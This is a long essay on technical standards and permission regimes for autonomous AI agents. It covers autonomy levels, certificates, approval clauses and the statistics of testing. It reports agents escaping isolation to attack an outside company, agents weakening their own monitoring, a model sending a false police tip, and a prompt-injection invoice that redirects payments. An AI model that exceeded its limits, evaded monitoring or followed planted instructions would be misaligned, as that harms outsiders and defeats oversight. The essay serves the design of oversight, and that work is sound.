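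The national figures are better evidence because they come from published lists, but they may still understate the influence of large companies. An officer on one national AI committee told the Observatory that about 20 people really follow the work and five at most write the text. A multinational can also join the national body of every country where it has a branch. One expert recalled hearing people from seven countries make very similar points in a meeting and later realising that they all had the same manager.

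In JTC 21, people at a meeting hear only a speaker's name and country, and consultants don't have to publicly declare whose interests they represent. Countries cast the votes, so a company with staff in seven delegations could influence seven votes without any country breaking a rule. IEEE SA's rules on disclosing affiliations and merging votes partly address this problem.

### What it costs to take part, and the bodies' reply

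The membership fee of a national standards body is a small expense for a large company, but a non-profit has to find money for the fee, travel and hotels and, above all, the staff time to take part. Natalia Giorgi of the European Trade Union Confederation (ETUC) told the Observatory that taking part in meetings while gathering her members' feedback is a full-time job. Another non-profit waited nine months to get access to the documents.

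The EU pays four organisations to represent consumers, workers, small businesses and the environment in standards work. According to the European Commission, their average annual grants are:

- €1.65 million for Small Business Standards
- €1.37 million for ANEC, which represents consumers
- €833,000 for ECOS, which represents environmental groups
- €366,000 for ETUC

These sums cover all their standards work, from toys to machinery, not only AI. None of the four organisations has a vote. A Commission evaluation found that EU money offsets most of their costs, while the Observatory considers the funding often insufficient. According to both, international work is harder to afford. The four have no automatic right to join ISO and IEC committees, yet at the end of 2023, 35% of CEN's standards and 81% of CENELEC's were direct adoptions of ISO or IEC documents.

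Defenders of the standards bodies can reasonably reply that anyone can apply to join through a national body. Anyone in a member country can also comment during the public enquiry without joining, as ETUC's *AI standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter 12* (2025) notes. Small Business Standards chairs the JTC 21 working group on risk and quality management, and ETUC leads the task group on inclusiveness. Civil society members told the Observatory that their work in the drafting groups was making a difference. The IEEE can also point to its one-third cap on each interest category.

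The Commission also defends industry's large role on the grounds that companies have the technical knowledge and will be the main users of the standards. It rejected the Observatory's proposal to copy the conflict-of-interest rules for its own expert groups, because those rules would exclude anyone who works for an AI provider. The Commission's argument is fair when applied to drafting, since a committee with nobody from the industry might well write an override clause that no developer could implement. It is less persuasive when applied to thresholds, because knowing how an agent works does not entitle a company to decide how many of its customers' payments the agent may misdirect.

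Appeals help less than the other safeguards. IEEE SA does not hear appeals against technical decisions, so a consumer group that lost a properly run ballot on error rates could not contest the result within the IEEE.

The European Ombudsman was also only partly satisfied with the European arrangements. In her April 2026 letter, *Meeting concerning how the European Commission ensures transparency, inclusiveness and accountability*, she accepted that the Commission had clarified its efforts on inclusiveness but considered the secrecy of minutes and membership unresolved. She noted that the Court of Justice had not ruled on whether the public may see such documents. Publishing the experts' employers would be an easy improvement and would at least settle the argument over percentages.

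### Autonomy that nobody should license

Some critics would object to a licence for certain agents even if a perfectly representative committee issued it. Mitchell, Ghosh and colleagues (2025), in *Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed*, put this view most directly. All four worked at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and tools. They arrange AI systems on a scale by how much of a program's behaviour the model controls:

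| System | What the model does | What people still control |
|---|---|---|
| Simple processor | Produces output that does not affect what the program does next | Everything |
| Router | Chooses between paths the developer wrote | How each path works |
| Tool call | Chooses a tool and its inputs | Which functions the program carries out |
| Multi-step agent | Decides what to do next and whether to continue | Which functions exist |
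| Fully autonomous agent | Writes and runs new code | Nothing |

They then collected claims about agents from research, product marketing, industry surveys and news reports, and sorted them under 14 values, such as accuracy, privacy and safety. For each value, they asked how the benefits and risks change as people give up control. They found that both grow for some values, including efficiency and assistance, and that the risks for privacy, safety and security increase with autonomy.

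Mitchell and colleagues oppose the last level mainly on grounds of security and safety. At the first four levels, the developer decides what code the agent can use and can, for instance, block it from contacting third parties. An agent that writes its own code could create a breach that no developer foresaw, or a process outside the limits that people set. They conclude that full autonomy has no clear benefit and many foreseeable harms, and that people should always keep some control. They also cite a false alarm in 1980, when computers reported more than 2,000 Soviet missiles heading for North America and people discovered the error by checking other warning systems.

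If they are right, standards bodies are badly placed to deal with such agents. A committee can vote down a draft standard for fully autonomous agents, but that only leaves the agents without a standard. Only a law can ban them, as the AI Act bans social scoring (rating people's trustworthiness from their behaviour).

Supporters of full autonomy say it could help scientists understand human intelligence, compensate for human error, or lead to a general AI that helps with problems such as hunger and climate change. Mitchell and colleagues reply in their paper that even a general AI should remain under some human control. This seems a good answer, because none of these benefits plainly requires an agent that nobody can stop.

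A more difficult objection is that their definition of full autonomy does not match how much damage an agent can do. In the table, an agent is fully autonomous if it writes and runs new code. That includes a coding agent on an isolated computer with no internet connection, which can do little damage outside that computer, but not a multi-step agent with a fixed set of banking tools, which could empty an account. Elsewhere Mitchell and colleagues define full autonomy more narrowly, as writing and running code "beyond predefined constraints". This excludes the isolated coding agent, but then the claim is close to saying that nobody should build an agent without limits. Few developers would dispute that, and it leaves open the more difficult question of which limits are enough.

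Mitchell and colleagues could respond that an agent able to write code may find a way past its limits, so the isolated computer is less secure than it looks. This concern is serious, but it depends on how well the isolation works, which engineers can investigate. Mitchell and colleagues themselves call for new methods to verify that agents stay within their intended limits.

Their missile example also supports a different rule from the one they propose, which is that a person should approve any irreversible action, whether or not the system writes its own code. Whether a system may act alone would then depend on the action and the setting. Commercial practice has also changed since they wrote. In early 2025 they reported that technology companies were holding back agents that make purchases by themselves, but Google's payment protocol now has a mode that allows this.

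The remaining, narrower claim is that some actions should be left to people, however well an agent performs in tests. A standards body could help describe those actions precisely, but it has no power to forbid them.

### Rivalry between states

Governments want influence over AI standards for reasons besides safety. Sun Wei, an official at China's market regulator, said in November 2026 that China was leading the development of 29 foundational AI standards in ISO and IEC, on subjects such as data governance, human-machine interaction, safety and trustworthiness. *China Leads Development of 29 Foundational International AI Standards* (Fu, 2026) also reports Sun's figure of 49 further standards for particular industries and describes a shift from active participation to leadership. In the United States, NIST wants its agent initiative to spread secure agents "while cementing U.S. dominance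 at the technological frontier".

Sun was counting projects, while NIST was describing a lead in technology, although it also wants to maintain American leadership in the standards bodies. Leading a project gives a country influence over the first draft but not control of the result. Neither country can block an ISO standard alone. A draft fails if more than a quarter of the votes are negative, so if 40 countries voted, either country would need ten others to vote against it too.

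The two countries have kept working together on shared terms. In early 2025, a Huawei vice-president chaired SC 42 and the American National Standards Institute ran its secretariat. ETUC's *AI standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter 9* (2025) records that SC 42 published ISO/IEC 22989, a standard on AI concepts and terminology, in 2022 and that Europe adopted it the following year. Chinese officials also say that China led the drafting of a data quality standard that EU institutions use as a technical reference for assessing compliance.

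Countries would probably find it harder to agree on permissions than on terminology. A shared vocabulary helps every country's exporters, but a rule that makes agents wait for approval slows the companies that obey it. A government that expects its rival to ignore the rule has a reason to weaken it, or to vote for it and never enforce it. No treaty would oblige either country to apply the standard to its own companies' agents at home. This is an inference from incentives, since the published standards on terminology provide little evidence of how a vote on permissions would go.

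Agreeing on vocabulary can also be difficult. Europe accepted ISO's general AI terms but rejected its concept of risk, even though ISO and the EU are not rivals. Definitions seem to become contentious once a legal duty depends on them. The definition of "human approval" could too, because a country whose companies use one AI system to supervise another would want that supervision to count as human approval.

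Rival governments have nevertheless agreed on at least one limit. In November 2024 Presidents Biden and Xi affirmed that people should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. Their statement was short and had no means of enforcement, but it identified an action that both governments wanted to keep from machines. The presidents did not need a technical standard to make it. Any further agreements of this kind will probably start with a few catastrophic actions rather than with payments or prescriptions.

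### Standards with a public threshold

Few of these critics want to abolish technical standards. Giorgi sees some advantage in leaving technical details to standards bodies, since laws would otherwise become even more complex, but she would not let private organisations decide questions of fundamental rights. Mitchell and colleagues want developers to adopt clear levels of autonomy, reliable override systems and better verification methods, all of which a standards body could work on.

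Karen Yeung, a professor at the University of Birmingham, and her co-author Shaw would decide who sets a standard by how much political disagreement it attracts. The University of Birmingham's *European technical standard-setting process open to influence by industry players, experts warn* reports their proposal that the European Commission take charge of contested digital standards and issue them as common specifications. The AI Act allows such specifications only as a fallback.

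For the bank, a standard would define what counts as a misdirected payment and as a person's approval, and would set the number of transactions to test. A financial regulator would then decide, for example, that an agent may make payments of up to $1,000 alone if it misdirects no more than one in 200,000. The regulator would publish its reasons. Customers and banks could challenge the decision in court, and a later government could change it.

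Companies would still try to influence the regulator. Corporate Europe Observatory says industry lobbying weakened the AI Act, even though a parliament and elected governments negotiated it in a far more public process than any standards committee's. But when a public authority decides, people know who made the decision and have some means of reversing it.

The committee would also keep more influence than this division suggests. If it counted a payment as misdirected only when the customer complained, an agent could meet the regulator's limit while many errors went unnoticed. Consumer groups would therefore still need to take part in choosing the definitions, and would still need funding to do so.

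## What a standard for autonomous operation would have to specify

Suppose a regulator decides that a bank's agent may act alone on payments of up to $1,000. The bank's engineers would still want to know whether the permission remains valid after an update to the language model, whether two $900 payments to the same supplier count as one, and who has to respond if the agent stops at three in the morning. A technical standard could settle most of these questions in advance and leave the payment limit to the regulator.

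Researchers, companies and public agencies have each worked out parts of such a standard, though none of their proposals covers everything. It would need at least 11 clauses:

| Clause | What it has to settle |
|---|---|
| Unit approved | Which model, instructions, tools and environment the approval covers |
| Autonomy level | How much the design involves the user |
| Operating domain | The tasks, data, places and limits within which the agent may run |
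| Classes of action | Which actions are too costly, or too hard to undo, for the agent to take alone |
| Identity and authority | Which agent is acting, for whom, and who gave it the right to |
| Requests for approval | When the agent must ask, whom it asks, and what happens if nobody answers |
| Stopping | Who can stop the agent, and the condition in which it leaves its work |
| Records | What someone else can check afterwards |
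| Pass threshold | How well the agent must perform before it runs alone |
| Renewal | Which changes end the approval |
| Accountable party | Who answers for the result |

### The system and its surroundings

Approval for an agent to act alone has to cover its model, instructions, tools and environment together, because a change to any of them can change what the agent does. Approving only the model would not be enough, since the same model could sort one firm's email and pay another firm's bills.

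A standard would have to specify the operating domain, meaning the conditions in which a system may act alone, much as makers of self-driving cars state the roads and weather their cars can handle. Physical walls partly confine a warehouse robot, but engineers have to confine an agent with a web browser by limiting its access rights. They usually start from "least privilege", the principle that a program should have only the access its task requires. NCCoE's *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (2026), the concept paper from NIST's cybersecurity centre, asks how to apply this principle to an agent whose actions "might not be fully predictable when deployed".

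A cautious standard could list everything an agent may access and forbid the rest, so that an agent that needs an unlisted tool has to stop and ask. That seems right for payments, but it would severely limit a research assistant that has to read hundreds of websites. For such an agent, the standard could set tighter limits on what it may change or send than on what it may read.

The domain also has to cover what an agent can learn by combining data. A manager may be entitled to see a list of staff and the total salary bill for each department. An agent that combines them can work out the pay of anyone who is the only employee in a department. NCCoE raises the open question of whether a user who may see the separate pieces is also authorised to see the combined answer.

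### Five levels and a certificate

For the autonomy clause, Feng and colleagues offer the most developed scale. Its five levels take their names from the user's role:

| Level | User's role | What the agent does | What the user can do |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Operator | Helps on request; may suggest actions but waits for approval | Plans and directs all the work |
| 2 | Collaborator | Shares the planning and works in parallel with the user | Edits the agent's work or takes it over at any time |
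| 3 | Consultant | Plans and works for long periods, asking for advice and preferences | Comments, pauses the agent and requests changes |
| 4 | Approver | Works alone until it meets an obstacle or an action that needs a signature | Supplies what is missing; approves or rejects |
| 5 | Observer | Makes every decision | Reads the activity log and can use an emergency off-switch |

Level 4 shows why this clause would not be enough for a standard. Before a level 4 agent starts work, the user can specify which actions need approval. One bank might require approval for every payment, and another only for entering a password. Both agents would be at level 4, although the second would make payments without anyone approving them.

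Feng and colleagues doubt that level 5 is worth the risk in most cases, since small errors can compound over many steps. They make exceptions for closed environments whose effects cannot reach the outside world and for work so complex that a person who intervened would make it worse.

They then propose an *autonomy certificate*, a digital document that states the highest level at which an agent may operate, given its technical specifications and environment. The issuer would be a third party, which could be a government agency such as the UK AI Security Institute, a non-profit such as METR or a for-profit company. The developer would submit a working copy of the agent, deployed privately for testing, and an "autonomy case", an argument with evidence that the agent behaves at a given level and no higher. They model the autonomy case on the safety case, a structured argument that a system is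 acceptably safe for a stated use. The issuer would run its own private evaluations and then either issue the certificate or ask for a revised agent or case. The certificate would be stored with the agent's metadata, where other developers and agents could read it.

A change to the specifications or the environment can void the certificate. Feng and colleagues give the examples of adding a tool that can alter a database and moving from a document editor to a shared whiteboard. The developer would then repeat the procedure, perhaps faster if the change was minor.

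A level describes an agent's design, not its safety. A level 5 calculator is harmless, while a level 2 agent that invents drug interactions could mislead a doctor who works with it all day. Feng and colleagues make a similar point about an agent that could earn its own money. If a level 5 version succeeds alone and a level 4 version needs only one approval to succeed, the two are about equally risky when a user clicks "approve". They sensibly suggest that an autonomy case could form part of a safety case. A hospital that bought an agent based only on its certificate would know how often the agent asks for help but very little about how often it is wrong.

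### One robot, one task, one site

A level also doesn't specify where the agent may be used or for what. Eide and Holt (2026) address this for robots in *ARC* (Autonomous Robotics Compliance), which has three layers. An AI laboratory or benchmark group tests the model, independent reviewers certify the complete robot, and the operator of a site authorises it to work there. Eide and Holt's company, Wybe Labs, is developing the second and third layers. The preprint has not been peer reviewed, and they describe ARC as a proposal for others to test.

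Under the third layer, a *grant* binds one identified robot, one class of task and one site. A robot could hold a grant to move stock alone in a warehouse and a much more restrictive one in a care home, with exactly the same abilities in both. This is permission in its proper sense, and it differs from an autonomy certificate in several ways:

| | Autonomy certificate | ARC grant |
|---|---|---|
| Covers | An agent with given specifications in a given environment | One robot, one class of task, one site |
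| Issued by | A third party | The site operator and a named responsible person |
| Main evidence | An autonomy case and private evaluations | A capability profile and logged, supervised work at the site |
| At risk when | The specifications or environment change | Performance falls below set limits, or a serious incident occurs |

Eide and Holt use six autonomy levels, from A0 (a person drives the robot remotely) to A5 (no supervision or limits), and cap a robot's level according to its work. A robot that physically assists people can reach A2 at most, under live supervision. One that takes part in clinical procedures can reach only A1, and one that keeps learning on site can reach A3 at most. They define no way to qualify for A5 because they think the available evidence cannot support it.

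A grant begins as provisional. To earn full status at level A3 in an institution such as a care home, where the robot works near people and talks to them, it would need at least 400 supervised hours on the task at that site. The limit on interventions attributable to the robot is 0.25 per 100 hours, which over 400 hours comes to:

0.25 × 4 = 1 intervention

The robot must also respond correctly to exceptions at least 98% of the time, with no unresolved near-miss or injury. Eide and Holt concede that nobody has validated these numbers. If the robot later falls below its limits, it automatically loses a level. This is good because nobody has to argue for the demotion when the care home is short of staff.

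The weak point is that the operator, who saves on wages if the robot works alone, also helps decide whether it qualifies to do so. Someone at the site has to judge whether each intervention was "attributable" to the robot, and one generous judgment could turn a fail into a pass. An outside auditor would need the raw log as well as the totals.

This scheme suits software less well than robots. Biometric Update's *Kantara finds human identity risk models fall short for AI agents* points out that an agent has no fixed location, may exist for only seconds, and can be copied at scale. A thousand copies would accumulate 400 hours of work in 24 minutes, with almost no human supervision. A standard for software agents would do better to count transactions that a person has checked, and any permission it grants would have to specify how many copies may run at once.

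### Stakes, reversibility and when to ask

Some actions within a grant need more care than others. In Help Net Security's *The first ten lines of a command policy for AI coding agents* (2026), Vinay Thakker, chief technology officer of KloudStax, would give an agent that works on computer infrastructure one permission to propose a change and require a separate one to apply it. The agent could write the change and test the plan, but the change would need the same review as an engineer's before being applied. An agent that sorts support tickets could read the whole queue but change only labels and routing.

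The standard should classify other actions by what can follow from them before anyone is likely to notice, because classifying them by cost misses later harm. Bradshaw (2026), in *An AI Agent Is Not a Service Account*, imagines a purchasing agent that changes a supplier's bank details during a routine data fix, and a finance system that automatically approves the change. The edit costs nothing and a clerk can reverse it, but the next payment goes to whoever holds the new account, and that money may be impossible to recover.

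A standard that limits single actions would also have to limit their total over a day or a month, because an agent limited to $1,000 per payment can still spend $300,000 in 300 payments.

Some requests fall outside an agent's authority, however competent it is. Eide and Holt describe a care home resident who tells a robot, "Give me my insulin." The robot should recognise that it may not give medication, decline without upsetting the resident, call a nurse and record the exchange. A standard would have to require all four steps, because a robot that only refused would leave a person with diabetes waiting for insulin.

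For actions in between, the agent asks. It is tempting to make it ask about everything, but in August 2026 NIST warned against carrying outdated security practices over to agents, and "overusing Human-in-the-Loop approvals" was among them, according to Biometric Update's *NIST, European telcos converge on identity as foundation for agentic AI*. People who see too many requests start approving them by reflex. Suppose an agent places 240 orders a day and a careful check takes two minutes:

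240 × 2 minutes = 480 minutes, or 8 hours

Checking every order would take one employee a full eight-hour day, and she would probably be reading less carefully by the afternoon. If only one order in ten needed approval, the work would take her 48 minutes.

NIST's alternative is to approve a range of actions beforehand and stop the agent if it leaves that range. @IT's *ヒューマン・イン・ザ・ループ万能説崩壊 NISTが提唱するAIエージェント運用のあるべき姿*, a Japanese account of the August post, describes a version in which a person approves a "flight plan" before the agent begins. This works when somebody can foresee what the task will involve, but it helps less with an open-ended request, because an accurate plan would have to list everything the agent can reach.

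Deutsche Telekom and Vodafone tested an agent that turns contracts into rules for network access. The rules first go through a dry run. A person then has to approve any high-risk change to identities, and the companies introduce the rules in stages. They also feed the system conflicting or incomplete data to expose weaknesses. The dry run is especially worth copying into a standard because it lets the approver see what an action would do before agreeing to it.

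The approval clause also needs a rule for when the approver does not answer, for example because they have gone home. The agent should treat silence as a refusal. A developer under pressure to finish tasks might well choose to treat it as approval.

### Whose authority the agent carries

An approval is reliable only if the agent is really acting for the person who gave it. Many users give an agent their own login, a practice NIST criticised in the same August post. If the agent then makes a transfer, the bank's records show that the customer made it, and in a dispute nobody can easily tell which of them did.

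Thakker would give every agent its own identity. When an agent acts for a particular person, each request would also carry that person's identity, and the agent could do only what both the agent and the person are permitted to do. A junior clerk could not use an agent with broader permissions to see the payroll, and an agent permitted only to order stationery could do nothing more when the finance director used it.

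Booth (2026), in *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems*, turned ideas of this kind into ten tenets on 27 October, together with two NIST colleagues and Tom Clancy of MITRE, a non-profit research organisation. Biometric Update's *NIST sets 10 principles for AI agent identity and authorization* describes what they add up to:

- Every agent is an accountable identity, distinct from the people and systems it works for and traceable to whoever launched it.
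- Its access is minimal, temporary and revocable.
- People become involved as the stakes rise.
- The rules on what an agent may do stay separate from the agent's own decisions about what to try.
- A tamper-evident record covers its actions, and the agent cannot alter it.

Separating rules from decisions protects against a "confused deputy", a program with legitimate access that an outsider tricks into misusing it. A fraudster might hide a sentence in an invoice telling the agent to update the supplier's bank details, and the language model might well follow it. If a separate system decides what the agent may change, and always gives the same answer to the same request, the attempt fails however persuasive the invoice is. NIST holds that this defence also needs clear delegation and least privilege, since an agent allowed to edit bank details would pass the check.

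The tenets would fill much of the identity clause and parts of several others. NIST leaves each organisation to apply them according to its own risks, so it has not said how high the stakes must be before a person steps in. It also acknowledges that current standards and technology do not fully meet every tenet.

The World Bank has looked at the same problem from the side of a government office that receives a request from an agent. At a webinar on 11 November, its digital specialist Marie Eichholtzer rated how well existing public systems can answer the questions such an office has to ask. Biometric Update's *Digital ID cannot yet establish what AI agents are authorized to do* reports her ratings:

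| What the office needs to establish | Rating |
|---|---|
| That the person approving the action is who she claims to be | Strong |
| On whose behalf the agent is acting | Partial |
| That a person may represent a particular company | Weak |
| That this specific action falls within the agent's authority | "To be built" |

The last row matters most for permission to act alone. A government can check a citizen's identity very well and still have no way to tell whether her agent may renew her business licence or close the business. Even so, Abu Dhabi has an agent that renews trade licences before they expire, and Ukrainians can request income certificates through another. NCCoE also asks in its concept paper how an agent could prove its authority to perform a specific action, so the problem extends beyond public services. Google's payment protocol partly solves the problem for shopping, because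 sellers can check an order against signed limits, but a licence renewal has no price to check against a limit.

Eichholtzer also listed what every grant of authority should record: the principal (the person or company the agent acts for), who made the grant, who may act, the permitted acts and their limits, whether the actor needs someone else's agreement, whether the grant is still valid, and whether the actor may pass the authority on. This list could go into a standard almost unchanged. The last item deserves the most attention, because an agent that may delegate can hand a task to a second agent the principal has never heard of. To check a grant, an office could look it up in its own records, query an official register, as online services in Finland already can, or accept a digitally signed document from the agent.

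### Stopping, records and renewal

IEEE 7009 covers fail-safe design in general, but a standard for agents would have to define a safe state for software. Cutting the power can be the wrong choice. An agent that halts after taking a customer's money but before booking her flight leaves her worse off than if it had finished. Eide and Holt require a robot in difficulty to secure anything it is holding, announce its status, withdraw to a safe position, notify the responsible person and wait. A purchasing agent could follow much the same order: complete or cancel the current transaction, start nothing new, report what is unfinished and wait.

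An agent's credentials may also keep working after the program is stopped. Thakker warns that a refresh token, which renews an agent's access, is a long-lived secret if the agent can reach it. The person who presses the stop button should therefore be able to cancel access for every copy of the agent in the same step.

After an agent acts, somebody has to find out what happened, and the agent's own account is poor evidence. *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?*, a TechRadar article by the co-founder of the security company Mitiga, argues that agents have weakened their own monitoring in the past, and that companies should rely on logs written by the systems the agents act on. He sells security services, but his advice is sound and matches NIST's tenet on records. He also reports that one of Anthropic's models sent a false tip to the police in Philadelphia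 and that it went unnoticed for 72 days, by which time a company that deleted its logs after 30 days would have had no logs of the incident left to examine.

A standard should express the pass threshold as a number, define what counts as an error and set a minimum amount of evidence. An agent that meets the threshold should not keep its approval indefinitely. Kantara, an industry group that works on digital identity, uses the term "identity drift" for cases where an agent's abilities grow while its authorisation stays the same. Feng and colleagues propose that any change to the specifications or environment could invalidate a certificate. That is safe but may be impractical, because developers revise an agent's instructions constantly. A bank that had to seek approval for every minor correction would soon stop reporting them. A standard could instead require full renewal for a new model,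 a new tool or wider authority, and a short repeat test for smaller changes. It should also require suppliers to announce model updates, because a company that rents its model over the internet might otherwise not know that its approval had lapsed.

Finally, the approval needs to name a responsible person. The agent in Bradshaw's scenario had no named sponsor, and ARC requires a responsible person at each site. Naming someone helps only if that person can suspend the agent without asking permission; otherwise, it just gives the company someone to blame. It also doesn't settle who pays for losses. In Biometric Update's *Traceable evidence will form the basis of AI agents*, the payments lawyer Judie Rinearson notes that protection against fraudulent purchases by agents currently comes from credit card regulations. The large body of law on delegation was written for estate agents and other human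 representatives.

### An invented purchasing agent

The following clauses are for an invented furniture maker that wants an agent to buy supplies for its workshop and office. They follow the form of a standard, with the company's own figures filled in.

1. **Unit.** This approval covers one copy of the purchasing agent, with the model, instructions and tools listed in the annex, connected to the company's ordering system.
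2. **Level and domain.** The agent operates at level 4 or below. It may buy workshop and office supplies from suppliers on the approved list. "Approval" means approval by an employee.
3. **Spending limits.** The agent may spend up to $2,000 per request and $20,000 per calendar month without approval. All orders that serve the same request count together. The ordering system enforces these limits.
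4. **Actions needing approval.** The agent may prepare the following but not carry them out: a purchase above a limit, a first order from any supplier, a contract renewal, and a purchase above $500 without two competing quotes.
5. **Excluded actions.** The agent has no access to suppliers' bank details, to its own permissions or to the means of changing its records.
6. **Requests.** Each request for approval shows the item, price, supplier and reason. If the approver does not answer within one working day, the agent cancels the purchase.
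7. **Stop conditions.** The agent stops ordering if the ordering system rejects three orders in a day, if a price is more than 20% above the last one paid, if the log is unavailable, or if any purchasing employee presses stop.
8. **Safe state.** On stopping, the agent places no new orders, leaves accepted orders in place and lists unfinished ones. The ordering system cancels its credentials and alerts the purchasing manager.
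9. **Records.** The ordering system records every request, quote, approval, refusal and order, with the identities of the agent and the employee it acted for. The company keeps these records for two years.
10. **Threshold.** Before the agent orders alone, the purchasing manager checks 1,000 of its proposed orders. No more than five may be wrong. An order is wrong if it breaks a clause or differs from the request, whether or not anyone complains.
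11. **Renewal and accountability.** A new model, tool or spending limit ends this approval. The purchasing manager is accountable for the agent and may suspend it at any time.

Suppose the workshop asks for 60 sheets of plywood at $45 each, or $2,700 in total. The agent should request approval. If it splits the purchase into two orders of 30 sheets, each costs $1,350, which looks small enough on its own not to need approval. Clause 3 covers this if both orders carry the same request number. But the ordering system would still accept the first order and block only the second, so half the plywood would arrive without approval. To prevent that, the system would have to check the whole request against the limit before releasing any order. Most of the clauses probably involve a similar detail that is easy to miss, which is a good reason to have engineers draft them.

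In Bradshaw's scenario, an agent bought outside company policy, awarded business without competition, renewed contracts at outdated prices and edited bank details. Clauses 2, 4 and 5 would also have dealt with these failures, because each either requires a person's approval for such actions or prevents the agent from taking them.

A standards body could publish this text with the figures left blank. The furniture maker could sensibly set its own, because it bears most of the loss if the agent orders the wrong screws. A bank using the same template for its customers' payments would need to get the figures from its regulator.

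### An incident before any approval

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing for cybersecurity skills attacked the systems of Hugging Face, which had no part in the test. OpenAI had meant to keep about 1,200 agents isolated from one another. According to the investigation by METR and Redwood Research, the agents coordinated over an unsanctioned message board and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 of them joined the attack.

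Several of the 11 clauses would not have applied, because there was no product to approve and therefore no approved unit, pass threshold or approval to renew. There would also have been no autonomy certificate yet, because the procedure starts when a developer submits an agent. The issuer would then run its own private evaluations, and with a sufficiently capable agent, it would face the same danger as OpenAI did.

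The clauses on the operating domain, identity, stopping, records and accountability do make sense for a test. OpenAI already had a boundary in mind and the agents crossed it, so writing it into a standard would not have been enough. The standard would have to require someone to check that the boundary holds before the test begins and to monitor it while the test runs. Records evidently existed, since investigators could count the messages, but records limit the damage only if somebody reads them in time. ARC's provisional grants offer one possible way to extend a standard to testing. A company would need a temporary grant, with its own boundary and stop conditions, before it ran a capable agent at all.

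A limit on each agent would also have missed much of the problem. William Zhang of the World Bank compares running many agents to hosting a party for teenagers, where the host can't learn what the guests will do together by checking who comes in. The 11 clauses cover groups of agents only if the drafters add limits on communication between agents and on their combined activity. The ITU's focus group is considering work on collective behaviour.

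On 16 October, NIST and two US security agencies, the NSA and CISA, published ten voluntary practices for training and evaluating what the US government now calls "super intelligence". National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script* describes them. The agencies define a control incident as agents taking significant uninstructed actions that compromise the limits set by their operator. They advise organisations to assess the risks before a run, restrict network access, assume that agents will often find and exploit any misconfiguration, and be able to shut the agents down quickly.

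These practices cover much of what was missing in July, but their definition of a control incident excludes cases where an outsider tricks an agent with a hidden instruction, because the agencies treat the resulting action as instructed. That definition may help a laboratory diagnose a fault, but it would be a poor model for stop conditions. The furniture maker needs its agent to stop whether the bad order came from the agent's own reasoning or from a forged invoice.

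The practices also let the organisation's own leadership decide whether to start or resume a test, even though outsiders may be harmed. The Mitiga executive counts roughly 30 incidents that four AI companies disclosed between July and October, and in about half of them the agents reached an outside party. None of those outsiders was training or testing an agent at the time, so the practices were not written for them. He adds that OpenAI took 84 days to notify Australia of one breach. A standard that covered testing would need to set a much shorter deadline for telling the people affected.

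## Whether permission to act alone can be tested

The approval clause for the furniture maker's purchasing agent lets it order alone once a manager has checked 1,000 proposed orders and found no more than five wrong. A fairly poor agent can sometimes pass by luck, so if the manager finds exactly five errors, she can be 95% confident only that the agent gets fewer than about one order in 95 wrong. That is probably good enough for ordering screws and plywood. A regulator would want a much lower error rate for actions that could empty an account, and showing a rate ten times lower takes about ten times as many checks.

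### How many runs a pass threshold needs

Suppose the regulator requires that an agent take an unauthorised action in fewer than one in 10,000 runs, where a run is one complete task. If each order is a run, an agent that placed 240 orders a day and was exactly at that limit would exceed its authority about once every six weeks.

If each run has the same probability p of an unauthorised action, and the runs are independent, the chance of n runs in a row without one is:

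(1 − p)ⁿ

The tester needs enough runs that an agent at the limit would have at most a 5% chance of a clean record:

(1 − 0.0001)ⁿ ≤ 0.05

n ≥ ln 0.05 ÷ ln 0.9999 ≈ 29,956

About 30,000 clean runs are therefore enough for 95% confidence. As a shortcut, the tester can divide three by the limit, because ln 0.05 is about −3.

One bad run need not end the test. If the regulator allows one, the tester adds the chance of exactly one failure to the chance of none:

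(1 − p)ⁿ + np(1 − p)ⁿ⁻¹ ≤ 0.05

With p at one in 10,000, this takes about 47,000 runs. The longer test is fairer to good agents:

| Failures allowed | Runs needed | Chance that an agent ten times better than the limit passes |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 30,000 | 74% |
| 1 | 47,000 | 92% |
| 2 | 63,000 | 97% |

The tester has to choose a row before starting. If she plans for 30,000 clean runs but is willing to extend the test to 47,000 after one failure, an agent at the limit has a 7.6% chance of passing instead of 5%. A standard would have to forbid extending the test, because a developer whose agent has just failed will want to keep testing.

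Kalra and Paddock (2016), in *Driving to Safety*, asked the same question about self-driving cars for RAND, a research organisation. They used a rate of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles, according to *The Problem with Test Driving Autonomous Vehicles*. The formula gives:

ln 0.05 ÷ ln(1 − 0.0000000109) ≈ 275 million miles

A fleet of 100 cars averaging 25 miles an hour, day and night, would need about 12.5 years to drive 275 million miles without a death. Some of the comparisons Kalra and Paddock considered would take hundreds of billions of miles. They concluded that test-driving alone could not provide enough evidence of safety.

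Runs are cheaper than road miles, so 30,000 of them is not an absurd demand. The cost depends on the task. *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (Help Net Security, 2026) reports that in a recent cybersecurity test, the median run of OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra took 15.4 hours and cost $168. At that rate, 30,000 runs would cost about $5 million and take 19 days with 1,000 copies running at once. A large AI company could afford that, but most of its customers could not. Running so many capable agents at once also has dangers, as the attack on Hugging Face showed.

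Checking the results can take longer than producing them. If a bank's regulator allowed one misdirected payment in 200,000, the bank would need about 600,000 payments without an error to show that its system met that limit. A bank that makes a million payments a month would make that many in 18 days, but one employee spending two minutes on each would need about ten years of full-time work to confirm that they were all correct.

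### Why the assumptions fail for agents

The calculation requires independent runs, a stable probability of failure, and test conditions that match normal use. Tests of AI agents do not reliably meet any of these requirements.

Copies of an agent share a model, so if one copy misreads a kind of invoice, the others probably will too. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) ran one cybersecurity challenge 122 times with several models, and in ten runs an agent took unsanctioned action on the live internet against real people or organisations. AISI counted 19 such actions, 17 of them by a single model, Anthropic's Mythos 5, so the average rate across all the runs would have been a poor guide to any of the models.

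Statisticians correct for clusters with the formula:

effective runs = n ÷ (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

Here m is the number of runs per scenario, and ρ measures how alike the results within a scenario are, from 0 (unrelated) to 1 (identical). Suppose a tester writes 300 scenarios and runs each one 100 times. If ρ is only 0.1, the 30,000 runs provide as much evidence as about 2,750 independent ones. A record with no failures then supports an upper limit on the failure rate of about one in 900, rather than the one in 10,000 that 30,000 independent runs would support. The tester cannot estimate ρ from such a record because there are no failures to compare. She would do better to write more scenarios than to repeat the same ones.

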